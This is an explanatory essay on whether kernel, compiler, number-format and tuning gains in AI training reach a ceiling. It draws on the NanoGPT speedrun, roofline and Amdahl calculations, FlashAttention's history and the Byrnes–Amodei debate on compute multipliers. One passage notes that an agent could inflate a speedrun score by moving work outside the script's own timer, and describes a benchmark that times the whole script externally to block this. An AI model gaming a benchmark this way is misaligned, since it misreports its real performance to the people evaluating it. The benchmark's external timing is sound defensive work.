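# Do efficiency optimizations run out? The ceiling on kernel, compiler and tuning gains in automated AI research

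## How software makes AI training cheaper, and what compounding means

Training efficiency describes how much computation it takes to bring an AI model to a given level of performance. Developers improve it by buying better chips and by rewriting the software that runs on the chips they already own. AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to write code, run experiments and read the results, now do part of this rewriting. They have become good at making training code run faster. When training uses less computation, more is left for experiments, which lead to further savings, so the gains might compound. Alternatively, each saving might be a one-time gain, limited by the chip and the training recipe.

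### What a training run costs

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training begins with random parameters. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and computes the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the right tokens more probability. The program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter affected the loss. A rule called the optimizer uses this information to adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands of times or more.

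Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and engineers count it in FLOPs, single operations on decimal numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or four. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, adds a term that grows with the length of the text. Without that term, training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

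The time for the run is then

T = C / (u × P)

where C is the number of FLOPs the run needs, P is the peak throughput (the most FLOPs per second that all the chips together can perform at a given number format), and u is the utilization, the share of that peak that the run achieves. *All About Rooflines*, a guide to the limits of AI hardware, starts from the same division with u left at one. Arithmetic speed is only one of the three limits it lists. The others are the bandwidth for moving data and the memory for holding it, and a chip that waits for data does no arithmetic in the meantime. A standard activity monitor can miss this: as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out, a chip may register as busy while its useful output drops.

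Engineers therefore usually report u as model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is tokens per second times the FLOPs each token requires, divided by peak throughput. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining (the long main phase of training, on general text) on Nvidia B300 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second. Slow restarts lowered the average to 18%. On eight of those chips, the billion-parameter model above would take about 1 hour 50 minutes to train at full utilization and nearly 9 hours at 21%.

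*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a utilization target above 40% and explains why it is hard to reach in large runs. When engineers split a model across many chips, the chips spend time exchanging results (roughly 10–15% at 64 chips). If the model runs as a pipeline of four stages, some chips also sit idle at the start and end of each batch (another 15–25%). A run's headroom is the largest speed-up still available before it reaches a limit. If that limit is 100% utilization, the headroom is 1/0.21, or about 4.8 times, at 21% utilization and 2.5 times at 40%. Both figures overstate the achievable speed-up, since no large run eliminates all its communication.

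### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the public evidence on software gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that the engineer Keller Jordan founded in 2024 and runs through an open code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants try to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips in the least wall-clock time. The model must reach an average loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. His training run took 45 minutes, and by June 2026 the record was about 77 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang listed in Backlist (2026).

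Contestants must follow three rules. They may not alter the streams of training and validation text, though they may change how much of it the model reads at once. Because loss varies a little from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target; entries that change only the systems code are exempt from this requirement. And they may not switch on extra compiler options. The timing excludes compilation and warm-up. The model has about 124 million parameters. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), treats this as a cap on the parameters active for each token, with some variation, but the repository's rules include no such cap.

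A medium track keeps the same rules but lowers the target loss to 2.92, the level of a baseline with 350 million parameters. An optimizer track does not time the runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes it as a race to the target loss in the fewest training steps, in which the data and model architecture are fixed and entrants can change only the optimizer, the starting values and related settings. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gave agents a version of this task that also fixed the batch size and allowed only one forward pass per step. The agents started from a script that needed 3,325 steps. Under the task's constraints, every step uses nearly the same number of FLOPs, so the step count is nearly a direct measure of C.

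### Where each kind of change enters the formula

A FLOP gain lowers C, so the run reaches the same loss with fewer operations. A non-FLOP gain leaves C unchanged but performs the operations faster, either by raising u or by switching to a number format with a higher P. Gundlach makes the same distinction when he compares the contest's falling times with estimates of the FLOPs the runs used. The record list includes both kinds of gain.

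A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. Rewriting it to fetch data from memory in a better order raises u without changing the mathematics. For example, *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of that name improved the memory loads in several speedrun kernels, removed some needless recomputation, and lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. Removing the recomputation also improves utilization, because MFU doesn't count repeated computation as useful work.

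A compiler translates the model's code into machine instructions. A compiler gain comes from a better translation of the same code, for example one that fuses several operations so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. In October 2024 the record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes when Jordan upgraded PyTorch, the software library that contains the compiler and many ready-made kernels. Finding a better translation can take a long time. One compiler option that the organisers later banned saved about 3 seconds of a three-minute run but added about 25 minutes of compilation beforehand. That isn't worthwhile for a single short run, but if the same percentage carried over to a three-month run, it would save about a day and a half.

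Number formats act mainly on P. A chip can multiply 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and shorter numbers also take less time to move. When Jordan switched the model's intermediate values to a 16-bit format, the record fell from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. But rounding can hurt the model's accuracy, and extra training then has to make up the difference, so a change that raises P may also raise C. This probably happened in the contest in 2025. Four consecutive records changed only systems code and so skipped the statistical test, and a contestant later found that at least two of them averaged 3.281, just over the limit. Jordan suspected that his own earlier change to the constants for an 8-bit conversion was the cause, and he let the records stand.

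Papers also differ in which peak they use to calculate utilization. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* uses the peak for whichever format the run uses, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 16-bit peak, a move to 8-bit arithmetic shows up as higher utilization, which could in principle exceed 100%. Both conventions give the same training time, because u and P enter the calculation only as the product u × P.

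Non-FLOP gains are also chip-specific. *TrainBridge* (2026) ran the contest's record-setting programs on NPUs, a different family of AI processors. Record 50 took 563 seconds on NPUs, compared with 128 on GPUs. After agents tuned the code for NPUs, it took 257 seconds, a 2.2-fold speedup from software. Differences in peak throughput may account for some of the remaining gap.

Hyperparameters are training settings that the developer chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) or the batch size (how much text each step covers). A better setting usually lets the model learn more from each step, so the run reaches its target sooner and C falls. In January 2025 a contestant halved a single constant, a soft limit on the model's output scores, from 30 to 15, and the record dropped from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. The constant doesn't affect the amount of arithmetic in each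 step, so the saving must have come from needing fewer steps. Batch size affects both u and C, because a larger batch keeps the chip busier, which raises u, but can get less learning out of each token, which raises C.

Peak throughput does not directly cap this sort of tuning, because a chip already at 100% utilization would still finish in half the time if the run needed half the operations. New optimizers and architectures also reduce C, and by late 2025 contestants had cut the text needed to reach the target from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Some minimum must exist, since a model cannot learn English from no text, but no specification sheet lists it.

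### One-time factors, growth and the feedback loop

Suppose an engineer writes a kernel that makes training 1.2 times as fast. Ten years later, that kernel still gives a factor of 1.2 on the same chip. If engineers instead found a new improvement of 1.2 times every year, the gains would multiply, making training about 2.5 times as fast after five years and 6.2 times as fast after ten. This compounding growth requires engineers to keep finding new improvements.

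Separate gains multiply, whether they raise utilization or reduce C. Ten improvements of 5% each give a factor of 1.63, compared with 1.5 if they were added, but a finite list of improvements still has a finite product. Gains in utilization can end abruptly because it cannot exceed 100%. A run that starts at 40% reaches 99.5% after five successive gains of 1.2 times, so a sixth gain of that size is impossible. Six such gains in C would cut the operations to a third, and the formula would still allow a seventh.

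Researchers measure both kinds of gain as compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million, in a passage that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead multiplies a developer's compute by the efficiency gain and calls the result effective compute.

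A developer can spend that extra effective compute on research, which could start a feedback loop. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents look for improvements to a small language model by running experiments that each train for five minutes on one H100. A chip running continuously can complete 288 of these a day. If a 1.2 times speed-up let each experiment do the same work in 4 minutes 10 seconds, the chip could complete about 346. The 58 extra experiments may lead to another speed-up, which would allow still more experiments. Epoch AI describes a broader version for fully automated research, in which better software makes the AI researchers more capable or more numerous, and they then improve the software further.

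Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much further efficiency a given amount of additional research produces. If each round of extra experiments finds another 20%, growth continues at that rate. If the gains halve each time, from 20% to 10% to 5%, each one still makes some more research possible, but the feedback is too weak to sustain growth, and the total levels off at about 1.46 times the original speed. Growth models state the dividing line between these cases exactly.

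Developers point agents at this work early because checking it is quick and cheap. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the speedrun suits agents well because the runs are short, the hardware is fixed, and any two attempts can be compared by one number, the time to the target loss. An agent can edit the script, run it, read the result and try again without waiting for a person's opinion. The scoring still needs care, because an agent could move work outside the script's own timer. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) sets a speedrun task on eight A100 chips and removes any gain from doing this by having an outside program time the whole script from launch to exit, ignoring the training time the script reports. Judging whether a new line of research deserves a year of work takes much longer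 and can't be done by timing a run.

Byrnes thinks optimizations for a particular chip and training setup always have a ceiling, however much work they take, and cannot sustain exponential growth. Amodei describes a field that regularly finds new ways to multiply efficiency, most of them by a small factor. Anyone who expects acceleration can add that these gains multiply together and free up compute for the experiments that find the next ones.

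## The view that optimizations soon reach a ceiling

Whether optimizations run out depends on what one holds fixed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses "optimizations" to mean everything specific to one hardware configuration and one way of training: number formats, hand-written kernels, the way engineers split a model across chips. Most of these gains don't show up in a count of FLOPs. If a company keeps the same chips, model and training recipe and only tries to make the run more efficient, Byrnes guesses that it could end up perhaps 20 times faster than an early, careless version. If it starts many months in, with some of the easy improvements already made, he thinks a gain of about 3 times is still possible. He rejects the idea that the gains could keep multiplying, from 10 times after two years to 100 times after four and 1,000 times after six, because utilization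 can't pass 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit.

Both multipliers are guesses. Byrnes wrote the post quickly, says he has no experience training language models, and revised this part after readers objected to an earlier version. But his conclusion can hold even if the multipliers are wrong, as long as each kind of gain has a limit. Several of those limits can be calculated from a chip's specifications.

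### Utilization and memory traffic

In practice, a run at 40% utilization cannot gain the full factor of 2.5, because even the best kernels fall short of 100%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) puts well-optimized matrix multiplication, the operation that suits the chip best, at 80–90% of peak on the H100. Even if a whole run reached 85%, it would be only 2.1 times as fast as at 40%. Small runs can already get fairly close to that. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a utilization of up to 72% when training models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on Nvidia's older A100 chips, which leaves a factor of 1.4 at most.

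The roofline model explains why some kernels fall so far short. A kernel has to do arithmetic and also move data between the chip and its main memory. A well-written kernel does both at once, so its running time is at least the longer of the two:

T ≥ max(C / P, D / B)

C and P are the FLOPs and the peak throughput, as before. D is the number of bytes the kernel moves and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Dividing C by this time gives a limit on the kernel's speed:

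speed ≤ min(P, I × B), where I = C / D

I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs the kernel performs for each byte it moves. Plotted against I, the limit rises in a straight line until I reaches P / B, then stays flat, which gives the model its name. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its limit flattens at about 295 FLOPs per byte. Memory bandwidth limits any kernel with a lower intensity, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

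In attention, for example, each token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The kernel multiplies queries by keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. It then applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, to turn the scores into weights. Finally, it multiplies the weights by the values. For N tokens, the two multiplications take 4N²d FLOPs. A model runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. With 8,192 tokens and d = 128, one head needs 34 billion FLOPs, which takes 35 microseconds at the H100's peak speed.

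A textbook implementation writes all 67 million scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back too. At two bytes per number, these four transfers move 537 million bytes and take 160 microseconds. The intensity is 64 FLOPs per byte, far below the corner, so this kernel cannot exceed 22% of peak however well someone writes it. When Shah and colleagues timed standard attention at this size, it ran at 139 trillion FLOPs per second, or 14% of peak.

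FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids these trips to memory. It works through the table of scores in tiles small enough to stay on the chip, keeps running totals for the softmax, and never writes out the whole table. The kernel then only has to fetch the queries, keys and values and store the results, which takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The arithmetic still takes 35 microseconds, so the lower bound on the running time falls from 160 microseconds to 35, a factor of 4.6. Eliminating the remaining 2.5 microseconds of memory traffic would save no time, because that traffic already overlaps with the arithmetic.

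The same reasoning applies inside the chip. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. In one clock cycle, each of the B200's 148 processors can do 8,192 FLOPs of matrix multiplication, take 16 exponentials, and read 128 bytes from shared memory, a small on-chip store. For a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys with d = 128, the multiplications take 1,024 cycles, the exponentials also take 1,024, and the reads take 768. If the multiplications and exponentials ran one after the other, the matrix units would be idle at least half the time, whereas with perfect overlap they would never be idle. Overlapping can therefore make the kernel up to twice as fast. After that, the kernel can get faster only by doing fewer multiplications or by doing them in a number format the chip processes faster.

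### Number formats

A lower-precision format raises P itself. Halving the number of bits has generally doubled the rate of multiplication. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a B200 handles 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Going from 16 bits to one bit takes four halvings, which could raise P 16 times if each doubled the rate. A 16-bit run that starts at 40% utilization could gain another factor of 2.5 by reaching full utilization, for a total of 40 times. At the pace Byrnes rejects, ten times every two years, engineers would reach that limit of one-bit training at full utilization in a little over three years.

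Measured gains from shorter formats are smaller than the peak figures suggest. The fastest 16-bit kernel that Shah and colleagues tested reached 842 trillion FLOPs per second on the H100, and their 8-bit version reached 1,322 trillion. The 8-bit version is only 1.57 times as fast because the exponentials take as long as before. It is also less accurate. On test data with a few unusually large values, its typical output error was 48 times that of the 16-bit kernel, even with two techniques the team added to reduce it, and about 126 times without them. They left for later work the question of how much of this error a large training run could tolerate.

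Four-bit attention gains even less relative to its peak. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that a 4-bit kernel for the B200 lost most of its fourfold advantage in arithmetic. The B200 computes exponentials no faster than the H100, and converting the softmax weights to 4 bits adds work to what is already the slowest step. Only mixed versions, which kept the second multiplication in 8 or 16 bits, brought a speedup. The paper predicts that a mixed kernel will run about twice as fast as pure 16-bit attention on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

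*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports 2,998 trillion FLOPs per second on the GB200, a system built around Blackwell chips. That is 1.9 times the best 16-bit speed Zadouri and colleagues measured on a B200, with a quarter of the bits per number, though the machines and workloads differ. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and computes exponentials twice as fast, but the kernel ran the same task slightly slower on it, at 2,945 trillion FLOPs per second. The B300's on-chip memory for intermediate results was no larger, and the B300 in the test had fewer processors and a slightly lower top clock speed. Engineers are still working on these formats. *FLAMIA* (2026), for example, starts from the Attn-QAT kernel and adds the backward pass that training requires.

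The factor of two per halving depends on the chip's design. Nvidia gave the B300 more 4-bit throughput by building a different chip, and chip designers may do so again. But Byrnes's argument is about what software can do on the chip a company already has.

### Speeding up one part of a program

A kernel is only part of a training program, and Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

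S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Doubling the speed of a part that takes 30% of a program's running time makes the whole program 1 / (0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18, times as fast. If that part took no time at all, the program would be only 1.43 times as fast.

The early attention kernels show the effect. *FlashAttention-2* ran attention about twice as fast as the original FlashAttention, but made whole training runs at most 1.3 times as fast. The formula implies that attention took about 46% of the time in the run that gained most, and 30% after the speedup. These shares are rough because the two speedup figures come from different tests. Three further doublings of attention's speed would speed up the run by successive factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.05. Each doubling may take at least as much expert work as the last.

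The law does not cap the speedup of the program as a whole, since doubling the speed of every part would double the speed of the run. In a language model, though, most of the arithmetic outside attention consists of large matrix multiplications. Good kernels already run those at 80% of peak or better, which leaves too little room to double their speed.

### Tuning near the optimum

Hyperparameters have no specification sheet, so the argument for a ceiling on tuning takes a different form. Suppose x is a setting such as the learning rate (usually on a logarithmic scale) and x* is its best value. Close to x*, the loss of a smooth curve is approximately

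L(x) ≈ L* + k(x − x*)²

where L* is the lowest loss that tuning x can reach and k measures how sharply the curve bends. The bottom of this curve is nearly flat. If a sweep halves the distance to the best value, it removes three quarters of the excess loss. Halving the distance again removes 19% of the original excess, and the next halving removes 5%.

Meanwhile, further improvements take more runs to find and confirm. Suppose developers try random combinations of ten settings that all matter. The distance between the best of n trials and the optimum shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/10, and the excess loss shrinks as the square of that distance, so halving the excess loss takes about 32 times as many trials. Developers can do better by using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, but they still have to distinguish improvements from noise in the final loss. The number of runs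 needed to confirm an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size, so an improvement a quarter as large takes 16 times as many runs to confirm.

Byrnes thinks, based on common knowledge in the field and not on a measurement, that developers have kept their hyperparameters close to optimal all along, with one exception. The exception was the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers followed a rule that made models too large for their training data until 2022, when they switched to what is known as Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes suggests the correction came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a sweep of many large runs.

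This exception weakens the argument somewhat. The curve is flat near an optimum that someone has already found, but a setting that takes a lot of compute to test can stay far from its optimum for years. Settings that take little compute to test can too, like the constant that a NanoGPT speedrun contestant halved to cut the record time by about 5%. A new optimizer also brings new settings that nobody has tuned yet.

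### Attention kernels from the A100 to the B200

The history of attention kernels shows how quickly experts approach a ceiling and what happens when the chip changes. FlashAttention-2, from July 2023, reached 73% of the A100's peak, but only about 35% of the newer H100's. The H100 can fetch data and multiply matrices in the background while the rest of the chip does other work, but FlashAttention-2 mostly waited for each operation to finish before starting the next.

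Shah and colleagues redesigned the kernel to use these features. They assigned some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate. They also made two of the calculating groups alternate, so that one computed exponentials for softmax while the other multiplied matrices, and they overlapped some of this work within each group. In one test, the full kernel ran at 661 trillion FLOPs per second. Its speed fell to 582 trillion without the overlap between softmax and matrix multiplication, and to 570 trillion without separate groups of threads for fetching and calculating.

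FlashAttention-3 reached 740 trillion FLOPs per second in its first version, in July 2024, or 75% of the H100's peak. The final version, for a conference that December, reached 842 trillion, or 85%. The gain over FlashAttention-2 depended on the size of the attention heads. With 128 numbers per token, speed rose from 364 trillion to 760 trillion, or from 37% to 77% of peak. With 256, it rose from 337 trillion to 842 trillion, or from 34% to 85%. These are gains of 2.1 and 2.5 times, about 17 months after FlashAttention-2 appeared. At 85% of peak, 16-bit attention on the H100 could become at most 1.18 times faster.

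FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Nvidia's newer B200 chip, because Nvidia replaced the instructions it relies on. Nvidia also doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials or shared memory, so the bottlenecks changed. Zadouri and colleagues developed new techniques to address them. Their kernel calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation, which runs on arithmetic units outside the overloaded exponential unit. It also skips most of the corrections that earlier kernels made to the running softmax totals. In the backward pass, pairs of processors share data, which cuts the time for shared-memory traffic from 3,328 cycles per tile to 2,688, close to the 2,560 that the multiplications take.

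In March 2026, *FlashAttention-4* reported 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second, or 71% of peak. The conference version of the paper gives 1,605, also 71%. FlashAttention-4 was at first 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. Nvidia's engineers then adopted many of the same techniques, and cuDNN caught up.

| Kernel | Chip | Date of result | Best 16-bit speed (trillion FLOPs/s) | Share of peak |
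|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | July 2023 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 2024 | 364 | 37% |
| FlashAttention-3, first version | H100 | July 2024 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3, final version | H100 | December 2024 | 842 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | March 2026 | 1,613 | 71% |

Later gains on the B200 have been much smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a kernel that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 tasks. Much of that gain came from dense attention, in which every token attends to every other. Its forward pass ran 13.0% faster and its backward pass 10.4% faster. Language models usually train with causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With causal attention, the backward pass was 8.0% faster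 but the forward pass was 1.5% slower. The backward pass does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so if both originally ran at the same rate, causal attention gets about 5% faster overall. If attention takes 30% of the time in a training step, the whole step gets about 1.5% faster.

In one profile of the dense forward kernel, Stashuk and colleagues also found that the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so eliminating all the remaining idle time would raise throughput by only about 3.7%. Other parts of the kernel had more room to improve. In an earlier version of the backward pass, the matrix units were active 75.3% of the time. The profile also counts cycles at a fixed clock speed, and the chip may not sustain the clock speed that its advertised peak assumes. Still, for this one operation on a recent chip, expert engineers have come within a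 few percent of the limit set by the multiplications.

Between July 2023 and March 2026, the best 16-bit speed in the table rose by a factor of 7.0, while the chips' peak throughput rose by a factor of about 7.2. After two rewrites, the kernels therefore used about the same share of the chips' peak throughput as they had at the start. Byrnes compares this pattern to the Red Queen's remark to Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. Without the rewrites, much of the new hardware would have stood idle, but over the whole period they added almost no growth beyond that of the hardware.

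The same progress is therefore easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a developer whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it adds more chips. Its engineers then raise utilization back to 60%, and they might well record a compute multiplier of 1.5. But if an estimate of the company's compute already counts its growing stock of chips at full value, the multiplier counts part of that growth again. The same thing happens when engineers get a training recipe to work in a shorter number format that only the new chip supports. Byrnes suspects that such double counting helps explain Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold each year, but he can't check this because Amodei doesn't list the multipliers he has in mind.

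### When the setup changes

The ceiling applies to one setup at a time, and AI developers rarely keep a setup for long. They buy new chips, train larger models on more of them, let models take in longer text, and change the recipe. Byrnes accepts this and calls the result a never-ending stream of work. After each change, the old code achieves less than the new setup allows. On the H100, the gap for attention was a factor of 2.1 to 2.5.

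AI agents might close each gap faster than people do, but the benefit of that is also limited. Suppose a chip stays in use for two years, and the attention kernel's speed climbs steadily from 37% to 77% of the chip's peak over the first 17 months. The average over the two years is 63%. If agents reached 77% on the first day, the average would be 77%, or 1.23 times as high. Working even faster could not raise it further, though agents might find a better kernel than people did. By Amdahl's law, the gain for the whole training run would be smaller. Better tools already speed up this work. Zadouri and colleagues wrote their kernel in a Python-based system that compiles the forward pass in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3, so an engineer or an agent can try many more versions in a day.

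Some techniques also carry over from one chip to another. Zadouri and colleagues found that starting the longest pieces of work first made causal attention 4–8% faster on an H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. FlashAttention-3 had supposedly already come close to the limit. The gain is consistent with Byrnes's picture of a long tail of small improvements, and it stays below the ceiling.

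A calculated limit on a kernel's speed can also move, because it assumes a particular way of doing the computation. In the roofline analysis for FlashAttention-4, exponentials take as long as the multiplications on a B200. Stashuk and colleagues avoided this limit by replacing every exponential in the dense kernel's main loop with an approximation that takes little compute, is accurate enough for 16-bit numbers, and doesn't use the exponential unit. In the same analysis, shared-memory traffic in the backward pass takes slightly longer than the multiplications. They made it take less time than the multiplications by storing some partial results in a shorter format. Neither change affected the time the multiplications take.

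Even that time can fall if the kernel does fewer multiplications. In causal attention a token gives no weight to later tokens, so much of the table of scores is empty. Kernels have long skipped the tiles that are entirely empty. Stashuk and colleagues also skip the empty half of certain tiles along the diagonal, which removes 10% of the remaining multiplications for a text of 1,024 tokens and 1.5% at 8,192. This small reduction in FLOPs is possible even at 100% utilization.

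None of the hardware limits determine how far C can fall for the training run as a whole. Byrnes treats improvements to the learning algorithm as a separate category. He estimates that since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer design itself and well-chosen hyperparameters, they have cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He added up known innovations to get this figure, and raised it from 3–5 times to 10 after readers named several he had missed. His estimate covers only the gains researchers have found so far, whereas a chip's peak throughput limits the total gains possible on that chip.

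Byrnes wants to know whether people working on a machine-learning method usually get close to its best possible efficiency quickly, or leave improvements of many orders of magnitude that take thousands of person-years to find. He thinks the history of language models is weak evidence that people get close quickly. He doesn't conclude that AI progress will be slow, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and he thinks its arrival could be sudden if people get close to its efficiency ceiling quickly.

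## The view that small gains add up and pay for more research

Byrnes asks how far a company can speed up one setup, while Amodei looks at how much less a company pays for the same result each year as its chips, models and training recipes all change. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every leading AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers, many around 1.2, some around 2, and occasionally one around 10. Some come from changes to architecture and others from running the model more efficiently on the same chips. He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

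Amodei guesses that the cost of a given result now falls about fourfold each year. In 2020 his team estimated a 1.68-fold yearly fall, but that figure left out hardware and how efficiently it is used, and he thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since. Gains can multiply to fourfold in a year without a breakthrough. Eight gains of 1.2 times each multiply to 4.3, and one gain of 2 times and four of 1.2 times multiply to 4.1.

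He doesn't list multipliers, but he compares some costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, scored higher on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much. The price therefore fell by a factor of 6.3 a year, though the price of using a model also depends on running costs and profit margins. His other example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of $6 million. On his trend, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost 3 to 4 times less to train. He judges DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of 2 worse than those models, so a cost 8 times lower would be normal. He credits the savings mostly to engineering efficiency. Neither comparison separates software gains from hardware gains.

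Other companies have since reported large gains. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that new infrastructure and algorithmic work increased the compute efficiency of reinforcement learning sixfold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. xAI doesn't explain how much of the gain came from infrastructure or how long the work took.

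Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims a larger gain. Over nine months, Meta rebuilt its pretraining with changes to architecture, optimization and data curation. It says it can now match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training compute. At Amodei's rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 2.8 in nine months. Some of the difference may come from Meta catching up with other labs, although Meta says the new recipe is also more efficient than the leading base models it could compare. Meta compared training FLOPs, so faster kernels and higher utilization could not have contributed. It also used a series of small models to estimate the gain.

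Both figures are companies' claims about their own products, and each comes from a single large improvement. They make a fourfold gain in one year easier to believe, but they don't show that many small gains add up.

### When small gains multiply

One hundred successive gains of 1% make a run about 2.7 times as fast (1.01¹⁰⁰), compared with twice as fast if the gains added. A fourfold speedup in a year would take about 140 such gains, or one every two to three days. This assumes that each change makes the whole run 1% faster, even after all the earlier changes. If 100 changes each make a different hundredth of the run 1% faster, the whole run ends up only 1% faster.

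By Amdahl's law, larger gains on parts of a run don't multiply either. Suppose a run takes 100 seconds, of which attention takes 30 and communication between chips takes 20. Doubling the speed of both saves 15 and 10 seconds, so the run takes 75 seconds and is 1.33 times as fast. Multiplying the two speedups would wrongly give a factor of 4. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises this objection about FlashAttention, whose threefold speedup applies only to attention.

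Gains also fail to multiply when two changes remove the same waste. Suppose the chips spend 20 of the 100 seconds waiting for data. One engineer loads the data earlier and eliminates the wait, which makes the run 1.25 times as fast. Another sends the data in a shorter format, which on its own would halve the wait and make the run 1.11 times as fast. Together, the changes still make the run only 1.25 times as fast, because the first one already eliminates the wait.

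Improvements to the model can overlap too. Byrnes cites an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that removed improvements from a modern Transformer. Removing one component at a time did more harm than removing the whole package at once, apparently because the components worked well together. If developers measured each component by removing it and then multiplied the results, they would overstate the gain from the package.

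Retuning after each change also takes compute. A new optimizer may work best with a different learning rate, and developers who keep the old rate may lose part of the gain or wrongly reject the optimizer. If each of 100 changes needed 20 trial runs to retune the other settings, that would take 2,000 runs. With five-minute runs like those in *AutoScientists*, one chip could finish them in a week. For a large model, 2,000 runs would take too much compute, so developers tune on small models and rely on the results carrying over to large ones.

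A faster kernel that produces the same numbers doesn't change what the model learns, so it needs no retuning. The gains that are easiest to combine are therefore often limited by a chip's peak throughput.

### What the freed compute buys

The second part of the case is that a company can use the compute it saves to run more experiments. Suppose it has 100 chips, with 50 training its main model and 50 running experiments, and a software change makes everything 1.2 times as fast. The company now needs only about 42 chips to train the same model, so it can move 8 to experiments. The 58 experimental chips do the work of 70, so the company can run 1.4 times as many experiments on the same budget.

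Amodei argues that companies put the whole saving into training a better model, rather than training the same one as before, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. This fits xAI's account, in which it made a sixfold efficiency gain and also trained on more than ten times as much compute as before. In the example, the 50 chips would then stay on the main model, and the 50 experimental chips would do the work of 60.

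Even this smaller gain can disappear if experiments have to grow with the model. If a useful test needs a fixed fraction of the main run's compute, and the main run is now effectively 1.2 times as large, each test also needs 1.2 times as much, so the company runs the same number of tests as before. The freed compute helps most where a small test gives a reliable answer about a large model.

More experiments may also bring less than proportional progress. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that companies don't put most of their compute into research and training because returns are logarithmic. He said that raising that share from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, would bring little improvement. On a logarithmic curve every doubling is worth the same, so a factor of 1.4 is worth about half a doubling.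 A company that gets this gain from better software still avoids having to buy the chips.

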